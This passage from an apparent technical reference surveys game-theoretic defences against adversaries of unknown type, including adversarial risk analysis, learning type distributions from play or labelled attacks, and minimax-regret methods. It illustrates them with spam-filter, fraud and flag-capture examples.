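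Banks and colleagues accept that the result depends on the model of the opponent. They compare the defender to an employee asking for a raise, who will probably be disappointed if they have misjudged how the boss thinks. They reply that game theory needs types and a prior but gives no method for choosing them, whereas adversarial risk analysis builds them from quantities that an analyst can assess one at a time. They also say that its solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria based on single guesses at the attacker's payoffs. This is an argument against games that treat payoffs as known, but not against Bayesian games, which also treat them as uncertain.

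Bayesian Nash equilibrium and adversarial risk analysis can give different answers when both sides move at once. In such games, Bayesian Nash equilibrium assumes that both players hold the same prior and play the same equilibrium, in which case neither can gain by deviating alone. Adversarial risk analysis assumes nothing about what the attacker knows, but its solution is optimal only in expectation under the defender's own beliefs. It builds on an earlier Bayesian approach that Harsanyi, among others, criticised.

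In the spam game, a provider that expects 40% of spammers to alter their messages uses the plain filter, whereas in equilibrium it would use the hardened filter three quarters of the time. The table gives the provider's expected loss (calculated for this reference).

| Share of spammers who alter their messages | Plain filter | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the provider's forecast) | 3.0 | 3.3 |
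| 50% (the equilibrium share) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% (every low-cost spammer) | 5.0 | 4.1 |

The provider does better with the plain filter if its forecast is right, but much worse if the low-cost spammers discover its choice and respond as in the last row. The equilibrium mixture leaves them indifferent, so they have no reason to do so.

The advantage of adversarial risk analysis is that it can include attackers who don't play an equilibrium. Banks and colleagues give the example of a defender who thinks an opponent is equally likely to seek an equilibrium, not reason strategically, or reason one level deep. The defender can simulate all three kinds of opponent and combine the forecasts. This seems useful against spammers, who probably vary a lot in how carefully they plan, but it requires another set of probabilities, over how the attacker reasons.

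### Distributions over attacks

The group's newer work on classifiers no longer models what the attacker wants. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) puts a probability distribution on the altered input instead. One version adds random noise to the result of a standard attack, another mixes several kinds of attack, and a third trains a second neural network to generate attacks.

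They trained classifiers of handwritten digits on equal parts clean and attacked images for the noisy and generated attacks, and compared them with ordinary adversarial training. These are the accuracies at one attack strength:

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One attack with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
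| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a second network | 96% | 81% | 60% |

Adding noise to the training attacks greatly improved accuracy over ordinary training. But the ordinary training used only one-step attacks, whereas the usual version refines each attack over many steps, as Rios Insua and colleagues describe. The improvement over that stronger version could be much smaller.

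The mixture did best of the five, but Arce and colleagues note that it requires prior assumptions about the possible attacks. Its training included the same kind of attack as the tests, so p̂ covered the real attacker. The classifier trained against a second network used no list of attacks and was at most 10 points less accurate than the mixture in these tests.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) models the attacker's type explicitly in the problem of routing a convoy through a city during an insurgency. The traveller has a prior over opponent types and updates her beliefs along the way. The paper reports that she benefits from using adversarial risk analysis. The opponent knows all the payoffs and costs, so she doesn't have to model an opponent who is also learning about them.

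## Estimating the prior from simulated play and from observed attacks

Expert judgement can supply a prior when the defender has no other evidence. The defender may also be able to estimate the type distribution, either by simulating the game or by learning from real attacks. How well this works depends mostly on what the defender finds out after each attack.

### Playing against a simulated attacker

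Dasgupta and colleagues have the learner estimate p̂ through self-play before it meets a real attacker. The learner repeatedly plays the classifier-selection game against a simulated attacker. Each time, the learner picks a strategy for using its classifiers, the simulated attacker picks a perturbation strength and sends ten texts, and both receive their payoffs.

The possible sequences of moves form a tree. With three classifiers and four strengths, ten pairs of moves already allow about 62 billion sequences, so the learner explores only some of them, using a version of Monte Carlo tree search. In each trial, it follows one path down the tree for twenty moves. At each step, it takes the most promising next move if it has already tried them all. Otherwise, it tries a new move at random and plays out the rest of the path, choosing its own moves in proportion to their utility and the attacker's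 in proportion to p. It then credits the resulting payoffs to every move on the path, so that later trials favour moves that led to good results.

After each trial, the learner updates p̂ by one of two rules. The first, fictitious play, counts how often each type followed each classifier:

P(θᵢ | Lⱼ) = (times θᵢ followed Lⱼ) / (times the learner used Lⱼ)

The second applies Bayes' rule:

P(θᵢ | Lⱼ) = P(Lⱼ | θᵢ) P(θᵢ) / Σₖ P(Lⱼ | θₖ) P(θₖ)

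where P(Lⱼ | θᵢ) is the share of type θᵢ's appearances in which the learner was using Lⱼ.

For example, suppose 50 simulated rounds gave these counts (the numbers are invented, and the calculations were made for this reference):

| Classifier | Clean text | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 24 | 6 |
| L₂ | 12 | 8 |

Fictitious play estimates the probability of strength 3 after L₂ as 40%, because 8 of the 20 rounds with L₂ were strength-3 rounds. Bayes' rule uses how often L₂ occurred with each type, which was in 8 of the 14 strength-3 rounds (57%) and 12 of the 36 clean ones (33%). A learner that starts with equal priors on the two types would raise its estimate for strength 3 from 50% to 0.57/(0.57 + 0.33), or 63%. If it started from the overall frequency of strength 3, which is 28%, it would get 40%, the same as by counting.

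This use of Bayes' rule treats the learner's choice of classifier as the evidence. If the attacker draws its type without regard to the classifier, the learner chooses L₂ at the same rate against every type in the long run, and the posterior equals the prior. The rule can then estimate p only if P(θᵢ) itself comes from counting how often each type occurs.

### What the simulator already contains

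Dasgupta and colleagues drew a random p for each of ten runs. On average, p̂ came within 5% of p in about six trials under both rules, though fictitious play was faster. They measured the gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so 5% probably means a divergence of 0.05, which is a loose standard. With two types, an estimate of 65% for a true share of 50% would meet it.

The speed isn't surprising either. Six trials contain about 60 attacker moves, and estimating the frequencies of four types from 60 random draws gives an average divergence of about 0.025 (calculated for this reference).

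The main limitation is that p̂ converges to the distribution in the simulator. The simulated attacker draws moves from p, so somebody has to supply p before self-play can recover it. If a defender writes a simulator in which 10% of texts are strength-3 attacks, self-play will return about 10%, even if the real share is 60%. With the costs assumed earlier, the defender would then use the plain classifier and lose 0.0216 per query, the same as if it had guessed 10% without self-play.

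Self-play is more informative when the simulated attacker chooses its strength to maximise its own utility. The simulation then shows how attacks would change with the classifier, which the defender records by keeping separate counts for each classifier. But the defender has to specify that utility. This approach closely resembles the simulation in adversarial risk analysis, except that it uses one assumed attacker instead of many.

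### Learning from labelled attacks

A defender with records of past attacks doesn't need a simulator. Roussillon and Loiseau show how it can set its caps on attackers' gains directly from labelled data, in which each input is marked as ordinary or as an attack by a known type. In their game, an attack by type i costs the defender Gᵢ, and an ordinary input v costs it C(v)π_G(v), the false-alarm cost times the probability of flagging. The best caps minimise the average of these costs over all inputs. The sample-average method minimises the average over the labelled inputs instead, which amounts to minimising

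Σᵢ nᵢGᵢ + Σᵥ C(v)π_G(v)

where nᵢ is the number of attacks by type i in the data and the second sum runs over the ordinary inputs in the data.

The earlier example with two kinds of fraudster illustrates this (calculated for this reference). Suppose a bank has 10,000 labelled payments, of which 11 came from full-value fraudsters and 6 from half-value ones. Raising the cap g by €1 adds 11 + 6/2 = €14 to fraud losses but saves €0.006 on every valid payment above g. The added loss and the total saving are equal when 14/0.006, or about 2,333, valid payments lie above g. The bank therefore sorts its valid payments by amount and sets g at about the 2,333rd largest.

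The bank never estimates how common fraud is, how common each type is, or how ordinary payments are distributed. Not having to estimate the payment distribution matters most, because there may be far more possible inputs than the bank could ever observe. For the types, only the procedure differs, since the counts nᵢ serve as the prior and the caps are the same as if the bank had set p̂ to the frequencies in its data.

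The method also ignores the features of past attacks, which an ordinary learning algorithm would fit. Only the type of each attack enters the sum, because attackers will choose new inputs once the classifier changes.

Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of finding an exactly optimal set of caps approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows, however many inputs are possible. The theorem doesn't give the rate, which can be very low if the expected loss is almost flat around its minimum. The bank has only 17 frauds to estimate from, so the weight of 14 has a standard error of about 3.5, or 25%. If payments follow the exponential distribution assumed earlier, an error of that size raises the expected loss by only 1% to 2% (calculated for this reference).

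To use the method, the defender must know the type of every attack in the sample and the loss from a false alarm on every ordinary input. It must also know what each type would gain or lose by sending those inputs, and the smallest and largest amounts each type could gain.

### Adjusting the caps during use

A new service has no such records. Roussillon and Loiseau's online method starts with arbitrary caps and adjusts them after each input. At input number t:

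- After an attack by type i, it lowers that type's cap by 1/√t.
- After an ordinary input v that it sometimes flags, it raises the cap of the type that made the flagging necessary by C(v)/[uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)], also divided by √t.

If every fraudster is full-value, each fraud lowers the cap by €1/√t, and each valid payment above the cap raises it by €0.006/√t. The cap stops drifting when there are about 167 valid payments above it for every fraud, which is the same balance as before.

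The usual measure of such a method is its **regret**, the defender's total excess loss over all rounds compared with the best fixed strategy, given how attackers would have responded to that strategy. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed strategy. Reducing the bound on the remaining gap tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds.

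The bound depends on how much an attacker could gain, but not on the number of possible inputs. In the card-fraud data, the largest payment is €25,691. Even if the bank rescales the amounts to suit the method, the bound after T payments is about €38,500 times √T. For as many payments as the dataset contains, that is €72 per payment, whereas the best expected loss found earlier was about 34 cents (calculated for this reference). The guarantee is therefore of little use to the bank, although the method may do much better than its worst case. In Roussillon and Loiseau's simulations, the caps did approach their best values.

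The method requires almost the same information as the sample-average method. The defender must learn the type of every attack, including those that got through. It also assumes that each attacker best-responds to the current classifier.

### Seeing types or only actions

The online method relies on **type feedback**, in which the defender learns the attacker's type after each round. With **action feedback**, the defender sees only what the attacker did. Personnat and colleagues study both kinds of feedback for a leader who knows each type's payoffs but not how common each type is.

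In the spam example, if the provider can't see spammers' types and commits to using the hardened filter 80% of the time, no spammer alters anything. The provider's loss is then 2.6 for any share q of low-cost spammers (calculated for this reference), so the provider learns nothing about q.

If the provider switches to the plain filter, all the low-cost spammers alter their messages, and the share of altered spam reveals q. The loss during this trial is 1 + 5q, which reaches 5 at q = 0.8. If q is low, the provider loses more by never trying the plain filter. At q = 0.1, switching would reduce the loss from 2.6 to 1.5. With type feedback, the provider could learn q while using the 80% mixture.

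Personnat and colleagues' algorithm for action feedback works with the regions in which no type changes its response. The spam example has two, below and above 75% use of the hardened filter. The leader can use attackers' responses at one point in a region to estimate its own payoff throughout the region. The algorithm tries each region once, then repeatedly picks the one with the highest estimated payoff plus a bonus that shrinks as the leader gains experience of that region. The bonus makes the algorithm return to rarely tried regions until the evidence against them is strong.

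With type feedback, the leader does not need to explore deliberately. It uses the strategy that would have done best against the types it has seen so far.

The model also allows several followers per round, such as ten spammers facing the same filter on the same day. If each has ten possible types, there are ten billion combinations, but the leader's regret depends more on the number of actions available to the leader. With three actions and type feedback, regret grows roughly as √(3T), apart from logarithmic factors, even when the followers' types are correlated.

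The bounds for action feedback are much larger. One multiplies √T by the number of type combinations, and the other by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of leader actions. It is not known whether an algorithm can avoid both factors. All these results assume that no follower's payoff depends on what the other followers do, which may not hold for spammers who compete for the same customers.

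### When the payoffs are unknown as well

*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* drops the assumption that the leader knows each follower type's payoffs, and the kind of feedback the leader receives then matters far more.

With action feedback, every learning algorithm has some game in which its regret is exponential in the number of bits needed to write down the follower's payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, the regret is on the order of 2⁶⁴. In the games that prove this, only one small region of strategies is good for the leader, and the feedback is identical everywhere outside it.

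An example made for this reference shows how a mixture of types can hide such a region. A provider chooses a setting between 0 and 1, and the only good settings lie in an interval one millionth wide, whose location the provider doesn't know. Two attacker types are equally common. Below the interval, type 1 uses attack A and type 2 uses attack B. Above it, they swap attacks. Inside it, both do something harmless.

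A provider that sees only actions gets an even mix of A and B at every setting outside the interval, so it may have to try up to a million settings. If it also sees types, each attack shows whether its setting is too low or too high, so it can halve the remaining range each time and find the interval after about 20 attacks.

Real attackers' preferences are unlikely to cancel out so exactly. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works well in every game, but it doesn't show that typical games are this hard.

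With type feedback, Bollini and colleagues achieve regret of order √T, provided the number of leader actions is fixed. Their algorithm runs in epochs. Each has an accuracy level ε, which starts at 1/K for K types and halves from one epoch to the next. An epoch has three steps:

1. **Find the common types.** The leader plays any strategy still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds and counts the types. It keeps those with an estimated probability of at least 2ε. With high probability, every type it keeps has a true probability of at least ε, and every type it leaves out has one of at most 3ε.
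2. **Find where their responses change.** For each newly kept type, the leader repeats a strategy until that type appears, then records the response. By doing this for well-chosen strategies, it works out the boundaries between the type's responses. A type with probability ε appears about once every 1/ε rounds, so learning about rare types early would take too long.
3. **Discard bad strategies.** The leader combines the estimated probabilities with the boundaries and drops every strategy that is clearly worse than the best. The remaining ones are all within 14Kε of the optimum.

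When ε is small, an epoch lasts on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and each round loses at most a multiple of ε, so the regret from one epoch is proportional to 1/ε. The last epoch contributes the most, and by then ε is roughly 1/√T, so the total regret is on the order of √T.

The constants are large, however. With four types and a 1% chance of error in each count, the first count takes 54 rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs ten epochs to guarantee that all remaining strategies are within 0.05 of the optimum, and the count in the tenth epoch takes 14 million rounds (calculated for this reference). The regret also grows exponentially with the number of leader actions, and earlier research showed that this is unavoidable even with a single follower type.

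For one attacker per round, the results compare as follows.

| What the leader knows | Type feedback | Action feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Each type's payoffs | Order √T | Order √T, with larger constants |
| Not even the payoffs | Order √T for a fixed number of leader actions | Exponential in the bits of the payoffs |

Personnat and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √T, even when the payoffs are known. Under type feedback, not knowing the payoffs therefore slows learning but doesn't change the √T rate.

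### Whether defenders see types

An investigation can sometimes reveal an attacker's type. A bank, for example, may eventually learn how much of a stolen payment the fraudster kept. But such findings come late and cover only some attacks, whereas these algorithms assume a correct label after every round. Personnat and colleagues regard action feedback as more practical.

The best defence can make it impossible to infer the attacker's type from the attack, even for a defender who knows the payoffs. In the fraud example, both kinds of fraudster are indifferent among payments above the cap, so the amount needn't reveal which kind made the payment.

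Undiscovered attacks are missing from the data. Suppose two types are equally common, and the defender catches 80% of the first type's attacks and 20% of the second's. If it never learns about the rest, 80% of its recorded attacks will be from the first type, however many it records. The error can also grow, because a defender who believes the second type is rare will guard against it less. If it then catches only 10% of that type's attacks, the type's share of the records falls from 20% to 11% (calculated for this reference).

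A defender that randomises knows how likely it was to flag each attack, so it can correct the recorded counts by dividing them by that probability. In the example, 80 attacks recorded at a flagging probability of 80% stand for 100 actual attacks, as do 20 recorded at 20%. But this can't account for attacks that the defender never flags, such as fraudulent payments below the bank's cap.

In the sample-average method, undiscovered attacks also remain in the data as ordinary inputs. If half of each type's frauds in the bank's sample had gone undiscovered, the weight on fraud would have been 7 instead of 14. The bank would then sometimes flag about 1,167 valid payments instead of 2,333, and under the exponential assumption its expected loss would rise by about 8% (calculated for this reference). The problem is probably smaller for card fraud, which cardholders tend to notice, than for an intruder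 who secretly copies files.

### Beliefs built on a detector's output

A defender without reliable labels can use the output of its own detector instead, as in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026). A virtual power plant coordinates many small energy sources, often owned by consumers. Its operator makes small, secret changes to the output of some sources and checks whether the expected voltage changes appear at others. If they don't, someone may be falsifying measurements, changing commands or blocking messages.

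The operator holds a belief about the kind of attack and how aggressive and stealthy the attacker is. It updates this belief from the detector's output and uses it to guide its next secret changes. In a simulation of a small network, the belief moved towards the true kind of attack as evidence accumulated. On a larger network, the estimate of aggressiveness followed changes in the attacker but stayed too low.

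It is less clear that the belief improves the defence. Algikar and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning methods, TD3 and PPO, each with and without guidance from the belief. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on how well it identified which of three kinds of attack was under way.

| Network and test | TD3 alone | TD3 with belief | PPO alone | PPO with belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attacker changes | 0.571 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.572 |
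| Small, network changes | 0.608 | 0.699 | 0.652 | 0.591 |
| Small, both change | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.670 | 0.591 |
| Large, attacker changes | 0.513 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.649 |
| Large, network changes | 0.520 | 0.717 | 0.630 | 0.586 |
| Large, both change | 0.520 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.587 |

The belief raised TD3's score in all six tests and lowered PPO's in all six, so the paper's conclusion that its approach consistently beats plain reinforcement learning is too strong. Scores varied so much between the ten runs of each test that the differences for PPO could be due to chance, though TD3's gains on the large network probably aren't. On the small network, a defence that made its secret changes at random scored between 0.606 and 0.670, better than PPO with the belief and only slightly worse than TD3 with it.

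Detector errors also carry over into the defender's belief about attacker types. Suppose 30% of attacks are of one kind and 70% of another, and the detector labels 80% of each correctly. It will assign 38% of attacks to the first kind (calculated for this reference), and more data won't bring that figure closer to 30%. A defender who knows the error rates can work back to the true share, but needs some correctly labeled attacks to measure those rates.

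### Attackers who hide their type

Roussillon and Loiseau, Personnat and colleagues, and Bollini and colleagues all base their learning guarantees on the assumption that attackers care only about the current round. An attacker who expects to come back might imitate another type to mislead the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues mention this possibility, giving the example of an adversary that uses slow, suboptimal attacks.

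Suppose a single low-cost spammer sends all the spam in the spam example. The provider tests the plain filter for 10 days and then chooses a strategy for the next 90. If the spammer alters its messages from the start, it earns 4 a day during the test. The provider then switches to the 80% mixture, and the spammer earns 1 a day, for a total of 130. If the spammer waits until after the test to alter its messages, it earns 1 a day for the first 10 days. The provider keeps the plain filter, and the spammer earns 4 a day for the next 90, for a total of 370. In this second case the provider's average daily loss is 5.5, compared with 2.6 if it had used the mixture throughout (calculated for this reference).

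With these payoffs, an attacker benefits from hiding whenever the provider relies on the test result for longer than the test lasted. Hiding is less attractive when thousands of spammers share the same filter, because each gives up income by holding back but has little influence on the estimate. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that attackers are short-sighted when there are many small ones than when there is one large one.

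*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studies a follower who keeps the same hidden type throughout and maximises its total payoff over all rounds. It starts from a known result about pricing, which it calls the No Learning Theorem. No policy that adjusts the price to past purchases can earn more than charging the best single price every time. In one example, a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best single price is 96, which earns an average of 32 per round. A seller who knew the buyer's value could charge exactly that and earn an average of 46.3. But if the seller lowers the price after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 will refuse as well.

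Albert and colleagues show that pricing is an exception. Their proof uses a leader who plays the best fixed strategy in every round except the last. In the last round, the leader switches to a strategy tailored to a certain group of types, but only if the follower has acted like that group in every earlier round. Other types lose some payoff each round they imitate the group, and with enough rounds the total loss exceeds anything they could gain at the end.

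The policy works if the group responds differently from all other types and the leader would prefer a different strategy against it. For randomly generated games, the probability that no such group exists is at most a constant divided by the number of types. In simulations with five actions per player, a suitable group existed in 40 of 100 games with two types and in 71 of 100 games with five types.

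The gain may be small, since this policy makes only one use of what the leader has learned, while the best policy can use it sooner. In a small security game, a defender can protect one of two targets and faces one of two equally likely attacker types. The defender's average payoff per round is 0.5 with the best fixed strategy and 0.588 with the best five-round policy. If the defender knew the type from the start and used the best fixed strategy against that type, it would get 0.667 (calculated for this reference).

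These results assume that the leader already knows the type distribution and every type's payoffs, so they don't help a defender estimate that distribution. The leader learns only which type it faces. It must also announce its whole policy in advance and keep to it. In the proof, the other types have no reason to imitate the group because they know the leader won't use what it learns until the last round.

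A defender who retrains its classifier whenever new data arrive makes no such commitment. Albert and colleagues cite economic research on the "ratchet effect", in which a firm produces less than it could because good results would raise its future targets. An attacker who expects each success to bring a stricter filter has a similar reason to hold back.

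## Defences that depend less on the prior

Learning the type distribution takes time, and attackers who expect to return may distort what the defender learns. A defender can also choose a strategy that performs tolerably well even if p̂ is wrong. Some of these strategies use no probabilities, while others keep p̂ but allow for errors in it.

### Three rules on one table

The following example and its numbers were invented for this reference. An email provider has three filters and may face any one of three types of spammer. The table gives the provider's daily loss after each type has chosen its best response to the filter.

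| Filter | Careless spammer | Skilled spammer | Expert spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Moderately hardened | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Heavily hardened | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The provider's prior is 80% careless, 15% skilled and 5% expert. The Bayesian rule minimises expected loss, which is 2.05 for the plain filter, 2.50 for the moderate one and 6.10 for the heavy one, so it selects the plain filter. Minimax selects the heavy filter because its worst-case loss is 8, compared with 9 for the moderate filter and 10 for the plain one.

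A third rule, minimax regret, compares each loss with the smallest loss the provider could have had against the same type. The difference is the regret, which here is for a single type, not a total over many rounds. The plain filter's regrets are 0, 2 and 2, the moderate filter's are 1, 0 and 1, and the heavy filter's are 5, 3 and 0. The moderate filter is the minimax-regret choice because its maximum regret is the smallest. Randomising among the filters would not improve on either the minimax or the minimax-regret choice.

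Minimax selects the heavy filter because experts do the most harm whichever filter the provider uses. Compared with the moderate filter, the heavy filter lowers the provider's loss by 1 against experts but raises it by 4 against careless spammers. Minimax regret excludes harm that no filter could prevent.

Which rule does best depends on the true mix:

- The plain filter has the lowest expected loss if the share of careless spammers exceeds the share of experts plus twice the share of skilled ones. The Bayesian choice is therefore right even if the prior is off by quite a lot.
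- The heavy filter has the lowest expected loss only if experts make up at least three quarters of spammers. Minimax also makes sense for a provider that could survive a daily loss of 8 but not of 9.
- The moderate filter is best for the mixes in between. If the true shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, its expected loss is 5.8, compared with 6.7 for the plain filter and 7.0 for the heavy one.

Minimax regret is therefore a reasonable choice for a provider that knows little about the mix and has no fixed limit on its losses.

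A guarantee that averages over p̂ is much weaker against rare types than one that holds for every type. If a filter's average failure rate is at most ε, its failure rate against type i can be as high as ε/p̂ᵢ (derived for this reference). For example, a filter with an average failure rate of 1% could fail every time against a type that makes up 1% of attackers. A guarantee for every type also covers every mix of types, but a single difficult type can then determine the defence used against all the others.

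### The worst case over a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use minimax for their learner, which has one attempt and does not know the manipulation cost. The learner specifies a set C of plausible costs, for example by giving a lowest and a highest cost for each feature, and looks for the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over C. The guarantee still holds if the true cost later changes but stays in C.

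The error rate itself is hard to minimise, because it jumps when people switch from staying put to moving. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace it with a smoother quantity that is never lower, the strategic hinge loss:

max{0, 1 − y(β·x + k)}

Here β·x is a person's score, y is 1 for someone the classifier should accept and −1 for someone it should reject, and k is the most that anyone can raise their score. A larger k increases the loss on unqualified people but reduces it on qualified people, who can raise their scores to correct a wrong rejection. The worst cost in the set is therefore not always the one that makes manipulation easiest.

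The cost affects this loss only through k, so the learner can search over a single number instead of all cost matrices. The loss is piecewise linear in k, so an algorithm can find the worst value by sorting the training examples and checking the points where the segments meet.

During training, the learner alternates between finding the cost in C that is worst for its current classifier and adjusting the classifier slightly to reduce the loss under that cost. For the training to approach the best classifier, the loss must be convex. The hinge loss isn't convex for qualified people, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty proportional to k.

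A penalty weight equal to the share of qualified people is enough for any cost function. An ordinary penalty on large weights β may need to be far stronger. If the smallest entry in a diagonal cost matrix is 0.01, some datasets require a weight of at least 100 on the ordinary penalty.

After T steps, the learner's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by an amount at most proportional to 1/√T. Learning from a finite sample adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For the most common ways of measuring cost, the rate in T doesn't depend on the number of features.

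A version for data that arrive in small batches assigns weights to a finite list of costs from the set and raises the weights of those under which the classifier does badly. Its rate is the same apart from a logarithmic factor.

The guarantee bounds the worst-case error rate by the lowest worst-case hinge loss plus these gaps. This bound can be loose, because the hinge loss can be far above the error rate. The paper's main text proves these results but doesn't test the method on data.

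### How large the set should be

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the set no larger than necessary, because their convergence guarantees get worse as it grows. In the batch version, the number of costs grows in proportion to the width of the set, but the error bound depends on the width only through a logarithm. The loss that training converges to may matter more, since adding costs to the set can never reduce the worst-case loss.

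The loan example from the discussion of misdescribed types shows how abruptly this can happen (calculated for this reference). Qualified applicants start at height 0.02 and unqualified ones at −0.02, and half of applicants are qualified. If the learner knows only that applicants can climb between 1.00 and 1.03, a boundary at 1.015 makes no errors under any cost in the set, because unqualified applicants reach at most 1.01 and qualified ones at least 1.02. If the range extends to 1.05, every boundary has a 50% error rate under at least one possible cost, so minimax training can't find a classifier that works for the whole set.

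On less extreme data, the worst case worsens gradually. With the two Gaussian classes from the same discussion, whose centres are four standard deviations apart, a learner that chooses only the boundary's position should prepare for the middle of the range of possible reaches.

| Width of the range of reaches | Worst error rate, preparing for the middle | Worst error rate, preparing for one end |
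|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 standard deviation | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 standard deviations | 25.0% | 48.9% |

The middle column shows the minimax result, calculated for this reference. Minimax does much better than a guess at one end of the range, but halving the width of the range would help a learner about as much. These figures apply only if the true cost lies within the range, so a defender can't narrow the range just to get a better guarantee.

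### Regret when the mix of types can shift

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) addresses the danger that an informed opponent changes the type distribution on purpose. In its main example, one team searches for a flag hidden in one of several places, while the other team knows where it is and guards it. The searchers have a prior over the places, and their opponents may hide the flag more often where that prior makes the search weakest. The searchers correspond to the defender in the earlier games because they don't know the type, which here is the flag's location.

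For each type, the searchers' regret is the payoff they could have had by knowing the type, minus the payoff they get, with the opponents' strategy held fixed. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, the searchers minimise their largest regret over all types, and the informed team best-responds for each type. If R is the largest regret and bᵢ is the searchers' best payoff against type i, then for every type distribution μ

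expected payoff ≥ Σᵢ μᵢbᵢ − R

This holds because no type's regret exceeds R, so their average can't either. Aggarwal and How state the bound for a fixed strategy of the informed team. In equilibrium, it also holds whatever that team does, because its equilibrium strategy already minimises the searchers' payoff for each type (derived for this reference).

Protecting against every distribution can be wasteful if some types are certain to be rare, for example because terrain makes one hiding place impractical. Aggarwal and How therefore propose a version that makes limited use of the prior. The searchers choose a number δ and consider every distribution in which any group of types with a combined prior probability of at most δ still has a combined probability of at most δ. They minimise their worst expected regret over these distributions.

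In one example, five types have prior probabilities of 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%, and δ is 12%. The last two types can each have a probability of at most 12%, but the third type's probability can rise from 15% to 100%. Robust methods that allow only distributions close to the prior would exclude a change that large.

The best choice of δ isn't obvious, because raising it tightens some limits and loosens others. At δ = 20%, the third type is limited to 20%, but the type with a prior probability of 3% can also reach 20%. At δ = 0, no type with a positive prior probability is limited, and the method becomes ordinary minimax regret.

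The provider from the first example could use this method with δ = 10%, which limits experts to at most 10% of spammers. It would then use the plain filter a third of the time and the moderate filter the rest of the time (calculated for this reference). This mix has a worst expected regret of 0.73, compared with 1 for the moderate filter alone. If the prior is correct, the mix has an expected loss of 2.35, compared with 2.05 for the plain filter and 2.50 for the moderate one.

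Aggarwal and How prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists under standard conditions on the strategies and payoffs, but not that it is unique. Their guarantee has the same form as the one above, with R replaced by the worst expected regret over the allowed distributions. It doesn't ensure a higher payoff than other methods, either under any particular distribution or in the worst case.

In a small game in the paper, the prior over attacker types is 25%, 70% and 5%, and the allowed distributions give the rarest type a probability of at most 15%. The strategy that maximises the worst-case payoff over these distributions guarantees 0.627, compared with 0.435 for the regret strategy. The regret strategy has the higher average payoff over the same distributions, at 0.735 compared with 0.696.

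### The flag experiment

The main experiment pits three searchers against two guards on a map with three possible flag positions. The searchers' prior is 10%, 35% and 55%, and δ is 15%. The searchers get 1 for a capture and −1 otherwise, so a payoff difference of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of 10 percentage points in the chance of capture.

Aggarwal and How used reinforcement learning to train searchers under four rules, against each of three fixed opponents. They repeated this 24 times, starting all four rules from the same neural network each time. The table shows the worst expected regret of the limited-shift method minus that of each alternative, so a negative number means the limited-shift method did better.

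| Alternative | Opponent from the Bayesian equilibrium | Opponent from the minimax-regret equilibrium | Opponent from the limited-shift equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian response to the prior | −0.183 | −0.146 | −0.155 |
| Minimax regret over all distributions | −0.628 | −0.039* | −0.059 |
| Worst-case payoff over the same limited shifts | +0.013* | +0.033* | +0.005* |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

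The limited-shift method's worst-case payoff was also 0.16 to 0.21 higher than the Bayesian response's, equivalent to 8 to 11 percentage points in the chance of capture. The two had almost the same average payoff over the allowed distributions. The results varied a lot across the 24 repetitions. The limited-shift method had lower regret than the Bayesian response in 17, 14 or 13 of them, depending on the opponent.

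The last row shows no clear benefit from using regret instead of payoff. The experiment therefore supports preparing for shifts in the distribution, but not any particular way of measuring the damage.

The opponents also used fixed strategies, so the tests don't show what would happen if opponents adapted to the trained searchers. The training only approximates the best strategies, so the formal guarantee may not hold for the strategies it produced.

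### Caution that fades with evidence

Minimax regret treats the allowed distributions alike even if the defender has good evidence for one of them. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) makes the players' caution depend on how much they have learned. The same players meet repeatedly, and their types come from a distribution with an unknown parameter ζ. Each player starts with its own prior over ζ. After every round, all players see everyone's types and update their beliefs about ζ by Bayes' rule.

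A player faces two kinds of uncertainty. It doesn't know the other players' types in the current round, and it would not know them even if it knew the distribution. It also doesn't know the distribution itself, but this uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Tao and Xu define two equilibria that handle these differently:

- In the nested version, the player first measures the risk of an action for each possible ζ, and then measures the risk across the values of ζ. It can be more cautious about one kind of uncertainty than about the other.
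- In the predictive version, the player first averages the possible distributions into a single one, using its current beliefs about ζ as weights. It then applies one risk measure to the result.

In both cases, each player's strategy must minimise that player's measured risk, given the other players' strategies. A common risk measure is conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. Averaging over all outcomes gives the ordinary expected loss.

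The spam table can illustrate the nested version (calculated for this reference). Suppose the provider is 90% sure that the mix is 80%, 15% and 5%, as in its prior, but gives a 10% chance to a mix of 20%, 30% and 50%. The plain filter's expected losses under the two mixes are 2.05 and 6.7, and the moderate filter's are 2.5 and 5.8. A provider that averages over both mixes picks the plain filter, because its overall expected loss is 2.52, compared with 2.83 for the moderate filter.

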